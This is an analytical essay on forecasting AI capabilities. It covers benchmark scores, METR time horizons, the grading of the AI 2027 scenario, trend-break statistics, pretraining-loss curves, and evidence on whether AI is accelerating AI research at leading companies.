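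FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, shows how much the choice of scale matters. The best models solved under 2% of the problems in November 2024, 40% by December 2025 and 94% by September 2026. If we take the first score as 2%, extending a straight line through the first two scores gives 66% for September 2026, while doing the same with their log-odds gives 88%.

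This S-curve is easier to extrapolate than the spread of a new technology, because the ceiling is known in advance. But the score can't measure progress beyond the hardest question. The log-odds also depend on how many easy and hard questions the test includes. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, so claims that AI is improving exponentially may partly reflect the test's design.

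### Forecasts for 2026

LEAP collects forecasts from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records of forecasting geopolitical questions) and members of the public. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares the panel's forecasts and his own with what happened.

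| Quantity and date | Others' forecast | Todd's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Mostly lower than Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score, end of 2026 | Well below Todd's | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | Range included the outcome | 5.7% |
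| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $225 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. These results cover a single 18-month period of fast progress, in which a forecaster who always expects rapid progress would score well.

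Simply extrapolating recent data would have beaten the panel's forecast of time horizons. In August 2025 GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of about 27 minutes. Doubling every 207 days would bring the 80% horizon to 2.5 hours at the end of 2026, close to the panel's three. That month, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time for 2025 at around 135 days. That rate gives just over six hours, the same as Todd's forecast. Todd writes that his forecasts often fell halfway between the long-run trend and the faster trend since 2024, and that the faster one turned out to be right. He also admits that he read test scores as linear.

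Ajeya Cotra, whose Bio Anchors report had used compute to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, made a forecast of this kind in January 2026. The best model then was Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of about five hours. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and gave a 20% chance of more than 40. Within weeks, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours.

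METR had published doubling times for three periods by the end of January. The table applies each one for a year, starting from METR's estimate of 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025.

| Data used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |
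| Outcome | | About 40 hours |

The outcome is only approximate because METR had changed the tasks again. Still, the three extrapolations differ by a factor of almost five, and Cotra's judgement was more accurate than one of them and probably another. As with launch costs, the choice of starting year mattered more than the choice of whether to extrapolate.

### A famous mathematics problem

The largest miss was a forecast of when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. More than 1,000 AI researchers answered this question in a December 2024 survey, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI model's solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

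Nobody could have predicted the date by extrapolating a curve, because no earlier data included a solved problem of this kind. Test scores would at least have suggested that 2054 was too late. Todd, who was watching those scores, gave only a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. He hadn't expected FrontierMath scores to rise so quickly, and he thought finding new ideas might be much harder than solving difficult problems with known answers. He overestimated the gap between a high test score and a discovery, unlike forecasters of gene-based medicine, who had underestimated the steps between cheap sequencing and a working drug.

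### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a different kind of forecast, a scenario with dates and numbers throughout. It describes how AI might automate coding and then advance to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the pace of actual progress with the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. If a change predicted to take six months took eight, progress was at 75% of the predicted pace. They found that, overall, the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025. They later revised this to about 75%, and in August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70 to 90%.

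| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue of $18 billion in late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon on coding tasks | 66% of the pace on the published graph |

The last score was measured against a published graph that, because of an error, didn't match the forecasters' own model. Against the curve they had intended, the pace was 104%, though a strict scorer would use the published graph. Weighting every prediction equally also raises the mean from 65% to 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, but the 65% they reported is unflattering, and they published every prediction with its result.

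In this case, judgement predicted time horizons better than the long-run trend did. The scenario assumed that growth would speed up, and it apparently did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025. If horizons had doubled every 207 days, the best model of November 2025 would have had a horizon of about 140 minutes. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes, though with a range from 110 to 1,268.

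On SWE-bench Verified, the same forecasters were too optimistic. Respondents to a separate survey were also too optimistic, expecting a score of 88% by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81%. The starting score was already 72%, and on a log-odds scale, going from 72% to 85% is as large a step as going from 50% to 69%.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo put it later, between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

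### Ramez Naam's critique

An accurate forecast of a test score may still be a poor forecast of useful work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, who extrapolated solar prices in 2011, makes this argument against the best-known AI charts. He used data that OpenAI and Google published on how well AI handles their internal tasks. Faisal reports that Naam estimated the 80% time horizon at about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI.

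Naam compared these figures with horizons extrapolated from METR's data. To get the extrapolated horizons, he converted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI built from many benchmarks. The extrapolated horizon was 33 times longer than the real one for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google (about six hours compared with nine minutes). Horizons from the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 100 times longer. Naam also found that the gap had roughly tripled since June.

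In its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI accepts that there is a gap between checkable tasks and work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the same contrast. Results also vary greatly between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Without help, they completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours.

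That 46% suggests a 50% horizon of around two hours, about a twentieth of METR's working week. The gap is large at both success rates, but smaller at 50% than at 80%.

One of the three objections Naam records is that ECI may not be the ideal measure, because converting it into time horizons adds another source of error. But METR's estimate of a working week at 50% success corresponds to about eight hours at 80%, which is close to the six hours implied by Naam's Google comparison, so a better conversion is unlikely to remove most of the gap.

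Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures. If Anthropic does have a large lead, his results don't describe the best AI. The ratios of 33 and 41 would not change, though, because each compares a company's model with that company's own work.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Staff sometimes give an agent a task that nobody could complete as described, whereas METR's tasks are well specified, and people have completed most of them. Suppose 15% of real tasks are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the agent must succeed on $0.80/0.85 \approx 94\%$ of the possible ones. With the $\beta$ of 0.86 from METR's data, the impossible tasks would shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of five and the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.5, which fits the smaller gap at 50%.

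Whose time is measured could matter as much. OpenAI and Google may measure a task by how long their own staff would need, and the contractors behind METR's figures might take 5 to 18 times as long. Together with a modest share of impossible tasks, this difference could account for nearly all of a 33-fold gap.

Neither explanation accounts for a gap that triples in a few months unless the work itself changed, which it may have. OpenAI's September report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), describes researchers giving agents increasingly complex tasks as the agents improved, so the success rate on real work would rise more slowly than ability. In the same report, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that could handle some well-defined tasks of a few days. This is compatible with a horizon of minutes at 80% success, since the announcement covers selected tasks under human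 direction.

Naam is right that forecasters can't read dates for job automation directly off the METR chart. His data are weaker evidence that ability is growing slowly, because the companies' staff choose the tasks and can change what they choose, while METR's test set does not adapt in the same way. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, with unclear feedback or changing conditions, but improved on them at a similar rate. That finding predates most of the period Naam examines.

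### Why ability is getting harder to measure

METR needs tasks that a model usually completes and tasks that the model usually fails to estimate its time horizon. By early 2026, the best models could complete some of the hardest tasks in the set. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 was about 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement was "extremely noisy", according to Understanding AI. In May, METR began warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

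Longer tasks help, but timing people on them is expensive. In the original study, people spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. Three attempts at each of 20 week-long tasks would take about as much time. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set, METR had timed people on only five and used estimates for the rest. The human times in the November update are mostly estimates too.

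Some important work also has no answer that a computer can check. AI companies train models heavily on coding and mathematics because automatic checking makes that training easier, so a test built from checkable tasks covers the areas where progress is fastest. METR therefore asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research, and its staff judged none of the resulting designs good enough to use. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. This shows some progress, but a few tasks with broad grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time.

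### Technical and political forecasts

Forecasts of AI's technical progress have generally been more accurate than forecasts of how people would respond. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to develop into agents, and estimated the largest training run of 2024 at about $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda, which was milder than he had feared, and an internet split into ideological camps, which didn't happen. *AI 2027* also predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot still compete.

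These examples come from one forecaster and his colleagues, and Nardo chose them knowing the outcomes. But they agree with Wise's finding that American predictions from 1890 to 1940 were less accurate about a technology's effects than about the technology itself. Social forecasts can succeed when they predict little change. For example, Todd and most of the LEAP panel correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now.

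### The newest dates

Lifland and Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has reduced its reliance on time horizons. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues explained that nobody knows what horizon would correspond to an "automated coder", meaning AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers. If the uplift is $U$ now and has to reach $U^*$, and $U - 1$ doubles every $d$ months, the wait is

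$$d \log_2\frac{U^*-1}{U-1}$$

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20, which would be reached after 21 months, in May 2028. The date depends heavily on the present uplift, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees estimated theirs at 4, which would move the date to September 2027. METR had measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study that it thought was biased downwards, and even 1.2 would move the date to May 2029.

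After considering other evidence, Kokotajlo gave a median forecast of November 2027 for the arrival of an automated coder, Brendan Halstead gave January 2029, and Eli Lifland gave January 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, plausibly between 1.3 and 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

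They now forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their methods give the following dates.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Linear trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
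| Trend in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential trend in employees' estimates of AI's speed-up | Mid-2028 |

Agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on figures from Anthropic or on METR's assessment of the company. Outsiders can't properly check that assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The forecasts jumped because of one new estimate, and a later correction to that estimate could move them back.

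All the forecasters in the group now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is a higher standard than human-level AI. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, and trends in ability can't show whether governments or companies will do so.

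## Telling a change of trend from noise

The newest forecasts give earlier dates because METR concluded that Anthropic's progress had sped up. When new data depart from the old trend, a forecaster has to decide whether the rate has changed. Either answer can lead to bad forecasts, as both did after sequencing costs broke from their trend in 2008.

### Keep the old rate, adopt the new one or average them

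Suppose a quantity has doubled every year for a decade and then quadruples in a single year. It is now twice what it would have been had it kept doubling.

| Forecast | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the old line | 4 | 16 |
| Old rate, starting from the latest value | 8 | 32 |
| Average of the two rates (1.5 doublings a year) | 11 | 91 |
| New rate | 16 | 256 |

After three years, the highest forecast is 16 times the lowest. Averaging the rates limits the possible error. If growth either stays at the new rate or falls back to the old one, a forecast using the average will be off by a factor of 2.8 in both cases, while a forecast using one of the two rates will be either right or off by a factor of eight.

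One fast year is weak evidence of a lasting change. In Farmer and Lafond's data, a technology whose cost halves every year would typically have yearly noise with a standard deviation of about 0.55 in the natural log of cost. If the cost instead fell to a quarter in one year, the surprise would be $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, or 1.3 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about one year in ten. Two such years in a row would happen by chance about one time in 100, and three about one time in 1,000. These odds assume that shocks are independent, and runs of fast years are more common if shocks carry over from one year to the next.

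### How a two-segment fit works

The usual test for a trend break fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint $t_b$:

$$y_t = a + bt + c\,\max(0,\ t - t_b)$$

The slope is $b$ before the breakpoint $t_b$ and $b + c$ after it. For any given $t_b$, ordinary least squares finds the best $a$, $b$ and $c$. A computer repeats this for many values of $t_b$ and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared errors.

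Epoch AI tested whether two line segments fit its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) better than one line, using the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. Of the 5,000 breakpoints it tried, the best fit was 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after. The 90% range for the ratio of the slopes was 1.3 to 3.1. Measured by BIC, a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with extra parameters, the evidence for two segments was about 5.7 times as strong as for one line.

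Choosing the breakpoint after seeing the data makes such evidence look stronger than it is. Random errors always bend a series somewhere, and a search for the best breakpoint picks the place where they bend it most. If a forecaster names one date in advance, a test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 5% chance of finding a break that isn't there. If the forecaster can pick the best result from five independent dates, the chance rises to $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23%. Epoch AI's 5,000 dates amount to more than one independent test but far fewer than 5,000, because neighbouring dates give almost the same fit.

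Epoch AI counted the breakpoint as one parameter. If searching for the best breakpoint gave the curve as much freedom as two parameters, the ratio of 5.7 to 1 would fall to about 1.4 to 1. With three, BIC would favour the single line. Epoch AI also resampled the data at random 2,000 times, and BIC favoured two segments in about 80% of the samples. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on one or two models, but the samples all carry over chance patterns from the same data, so resampling doesn't correct for the search.

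Forecasters are safer if they date the break using evidence other than the curve and test the fit on data they have not used.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It compares eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of a series, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added another point and repeated this. On three of four measures of ability, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024.

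The three measures were ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. They lean heavily towards easily checked work in programming and mathematics. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Part of the speed-up in time horizons may also come from the flat stretch Fithian found in the difficulty of tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long.

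Epoch AI updated the two ECI lines in September 2026 and found that records by non-reasoning models had risen by about 6 points a year, and records by reasoning models by about 14. The reasoning line also began 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. A two-segment fit can't show a jump because its lines have to meet, so the jump shifts the breakpoint earlier. That probably explains why the first analysis dated the break to April 2024, five months before any reasoning model was on sale.

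A forecaster who accepted the jump in September 2024 but expected the old rate to resume would have predicted a record of about 148 for June 2026. The actual record was 162.5, which is 14 points higher, or more than two years of progress at the old rate. But the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-mini, was no reason to abandon that rate, because its score of 136.6 was just inside the 90% range around the old trend line, which reached 137.7. Three months later, o1 scored 142.7, well above the range's upper limit of about 139. Even then, two high scores could have meant a jump with no change in slope.

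By the end of 2025, there was enough data to make the choice properly. The table extends each rate from 155.1, the best score of December 2025.

| Rate | Forecast for 9 June 2026 | Forecast for 13 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Old (8.3 a year) | 159.2 | 160.7 |
| Average (11.9) | 160.9 | 163.1 |
| New (15.5) | 162.7 | 165.4 |
| Actual record | 162.5 | 162.5 |

The forecast using the new rate was almost exactly right in June. By August it was three points too high because no model had set a record in between, and the average did best. The index rises only when a company releases a better model, so the fast forecast tends to look better on the day of a record and the slow one just before the next record.

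By then, few people were still betting on the old rate, which implied a record of about 164 at the end of 2026. In March, traders in Manifold's prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* gave only about a 17% chance to anything below 165, and thought 170 to 175 most likely. Others expected the faster rate to fade during 2026, because companies had been raising the share of computing power that goes to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and could do that only once. The reasoning is sensible, but METR's time horizons were still doubling in under four months in November. Todd had published a projection in 2025 for a "continuation of trend" to the end of 2026, and found that it was too slow as well.

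### OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published a series of pretraining losses whose trend changes much more sharply. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. For each token (a word or part of one), the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. Raising $e$ to the power of the average loss gives the perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

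Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. They fitted two line segments to the figures, leaving out a model that OpenAI uses only internally. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by 2% a year before the break and by 14% a year after it. On the fitted line, loss fell more in the nine months after the break than in all the years from GPT-3.5 to the break.

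The sevenfold ratio is uncertain because the old slope is so close to zero that a small change in it alters the ratio a lot. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's own range is four- to tenfold, depending on the fit. The forecast depends on the slopes rather than their ratio. Over three years, loss would fall by 0.07 at the old rate, 0.27 at the average rate and 0.47 at the new rate.

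In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the acceleration is probably real, but he collects several doubts about the data. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small, and the researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens. A token that covers more text is harder to predict, so loss per token can rise even when the model is no worse. The change could have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the early line too flat, but it can't explain a steep fall in 2026.

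### Why loss and ability break at different times

Loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's ECI score rose from 126 to 153. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a clearer example. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but their ability scores were 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning comes after the stage that loss measures, as Kaplan points out, so the loss curve could not show the 2024 break in ability.

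The 2026 break in loss does not appear in measures of ability, which is harder to explain. Between early February and mid-August, the ECI record rose at about 12 points a year, no faster than before. METR's capability index, MCI, shows no break at that time either.

Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a 5 December note that Techkoll describes. They think models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to work through a problem at length. ECI and MCI don't limit how much a model writes, so scores can rise because the underlying model predicts text better or because it makes better use of a long answer. According to the note, how much each contributes has varied across OpenAI's models. In 2024 and 2025, better use of long answers could have raised scores while loss did not change.

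This explains the earlier years well. It explains 2026 only if gains from longer answers also slowed just as loss began to fall, keeping the total on its old trend, which would be quite a coincidence. The researchers present the idea only as a possibility, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was almost flat. The companies measured loss on different text, so the levels and slopes of their curves are not directly comparable.

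### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR found that Anthropic's progress on AECI, the company's internal version of ECI, had accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). The comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI but, according to EconoTimes, had no decisive evidence of the cause. METR also acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

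Other fits to the same chart give a smaller change. In the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) fitted an upward jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models appeared, followed by a steeper line. In this fit, the slope rises by a factor of 1.6 or 1.7. METR had ruled out a jump alone, but not a jump combined with a smaller change of slope. dprkay also notes that the error bars are wide enough for the whole pattern to be noise, and that two of the 11 Anthropic researchers whom METR quotes named hiring as a main cause. A third favoured a cause other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

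### Is AI speeding up research?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of progress. Effective compute grows at the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithms, $g_C + g_A$. If compute keeps growing as before, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor $x$, where

$$g_C + x\,g_A = 2(g_C + g_A), \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = 2 + \frac{g_C}{g_A}$$

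$x$ would be 3 if algorithms and compute had contributed equally, and 2.5 if algorithms had contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so progress grows with the square root of labour. AI must therefore multiply labour by $x^2$, or four to nine, to make progress $x$ times faster. She raises this estimate to about ten because researchers would also use up the easy ideas faster, making new ones harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve.

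Cotra finds this agreement surprisingly good. But staff estimates are poor evidence of speed, and someone who doubts a tenfold gain could use the same arithmetic to argue that AI caused only part of the acceleration. If algorithms account for most recent progress, as Kaplan reports, $x$ is closer to 2 and the required initial gain in labour is closer to fourfold.

Forecasts depend heavily on whether AI is causing the acceleration. If better AI speeds up research, which in turn produces better AI, progress should keep accelerating, and Cotra calculates that simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year.

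### One speed-up at each company

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, replies to METR that each company may have sped up only once. On this reading, OpenAI's rate roughly doubled in 2024 with reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Nobody credits AI assistance for OpenAI's speed-up, because AI agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's could have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

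Epoch AI's ECI scores allow a rough check. The table shows how many points per year each company's best score rose, using GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro for OpenAI, and Claude 2, 3.5 Sonnet, Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5 for Anthropic.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to mid-2024 | 2 | 11 |
| Mid-2024 to autumn 2025 | 15 | 13 |
| Autumn 2025 to the company's best score in early or mid-2026 | 21 | 22 |
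| Autumn 2025 to mid-August 2026 | 13 | 18 |

The figures up to autumn 2025 support nostalgebraist's explanation. OpenAI sped up sharply in 2024, and Anthropic barely did. The later figures are less clear because the result depends on where the measurement ends. Both companies sped up again if it ends at each company's best score, which would count against a single speed-up at OpenAI, but only Anthropic did if it ends in mid-August. Anthropic had also released a reasoning model by February 2025, so the explanation requires that Anthropic took a long time to go from first using the method to using it on a large scale.

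An industry-wide trend can therefore bend because the leader changes. Totals can also bend when the mix of their parts changes. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic had become a larger part of the total.

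### Delayed work arriving at once

OpenAI's loss curve may have a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. Once OpenAI fixed its problems, it could apply all that research and also use computing power it had not yet put into pretraining. gw calls this the null hypothesis, or default explanation.

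If gw is right, the flat years were the exception. Averaged over the whole period since GPT-3.5, loss fell by 0.04 to 0.05 a year, about twice the old slope but less than a third of the new one. The break was weaker at Anthropic, whose loss had never stalled, which also fits gw's explanation. But delays at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, or why its AECI scores began rising faster.

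### What further data would show

If we knew the training compute for each of OpenAI's models, we could tell how much of the fall in loss came from larger training runs. If most of it did, AI-assisted research would be a weaker explanation. If loss fell much further than expected from the extra compute, algorithms must have improved, though people may have made those improvements during the two delayed years. It would also help to know when each model finished training, because a company can hold a model back and then release several close together.

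Companies could also measure loss per character on the same text, which would remove the effect of different tokens. To test the explanation in METR's December note, researchers could recalculate ECI with a strict limit on answer length. If the note is right, those scores should rise faster from early 2026, as would be expected from loss.

Equivalent figures from Google would help show whether the acceleration came from AI assistance or a one-off change in training. If coding agents caused it, companies with similar agents should have sped up at about the same time. If reinforcement learning caused it, each company should have sped up when it began using the method on a large scale. A more direct test would be to randomly assign research projects to teams with and without the newest models, but few companies would want to slow half their projects.

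New models will provide evidence even if companies disclose nothing else. Over the year from November 2026, OpenAI's loss should fall by less than 0.05 if delayed work caused the break, and by about 0.16 if the new rate lasts. On AECI, dprkay puts Anthropic's recent rate at about 29 points a year. The rate would stay near that figure after a one-off change, but should rise if AI keeps speeding up its own development. Forecasters who write down these predictions now and test them only on models released later won't have to correct for a search over breakpoints.
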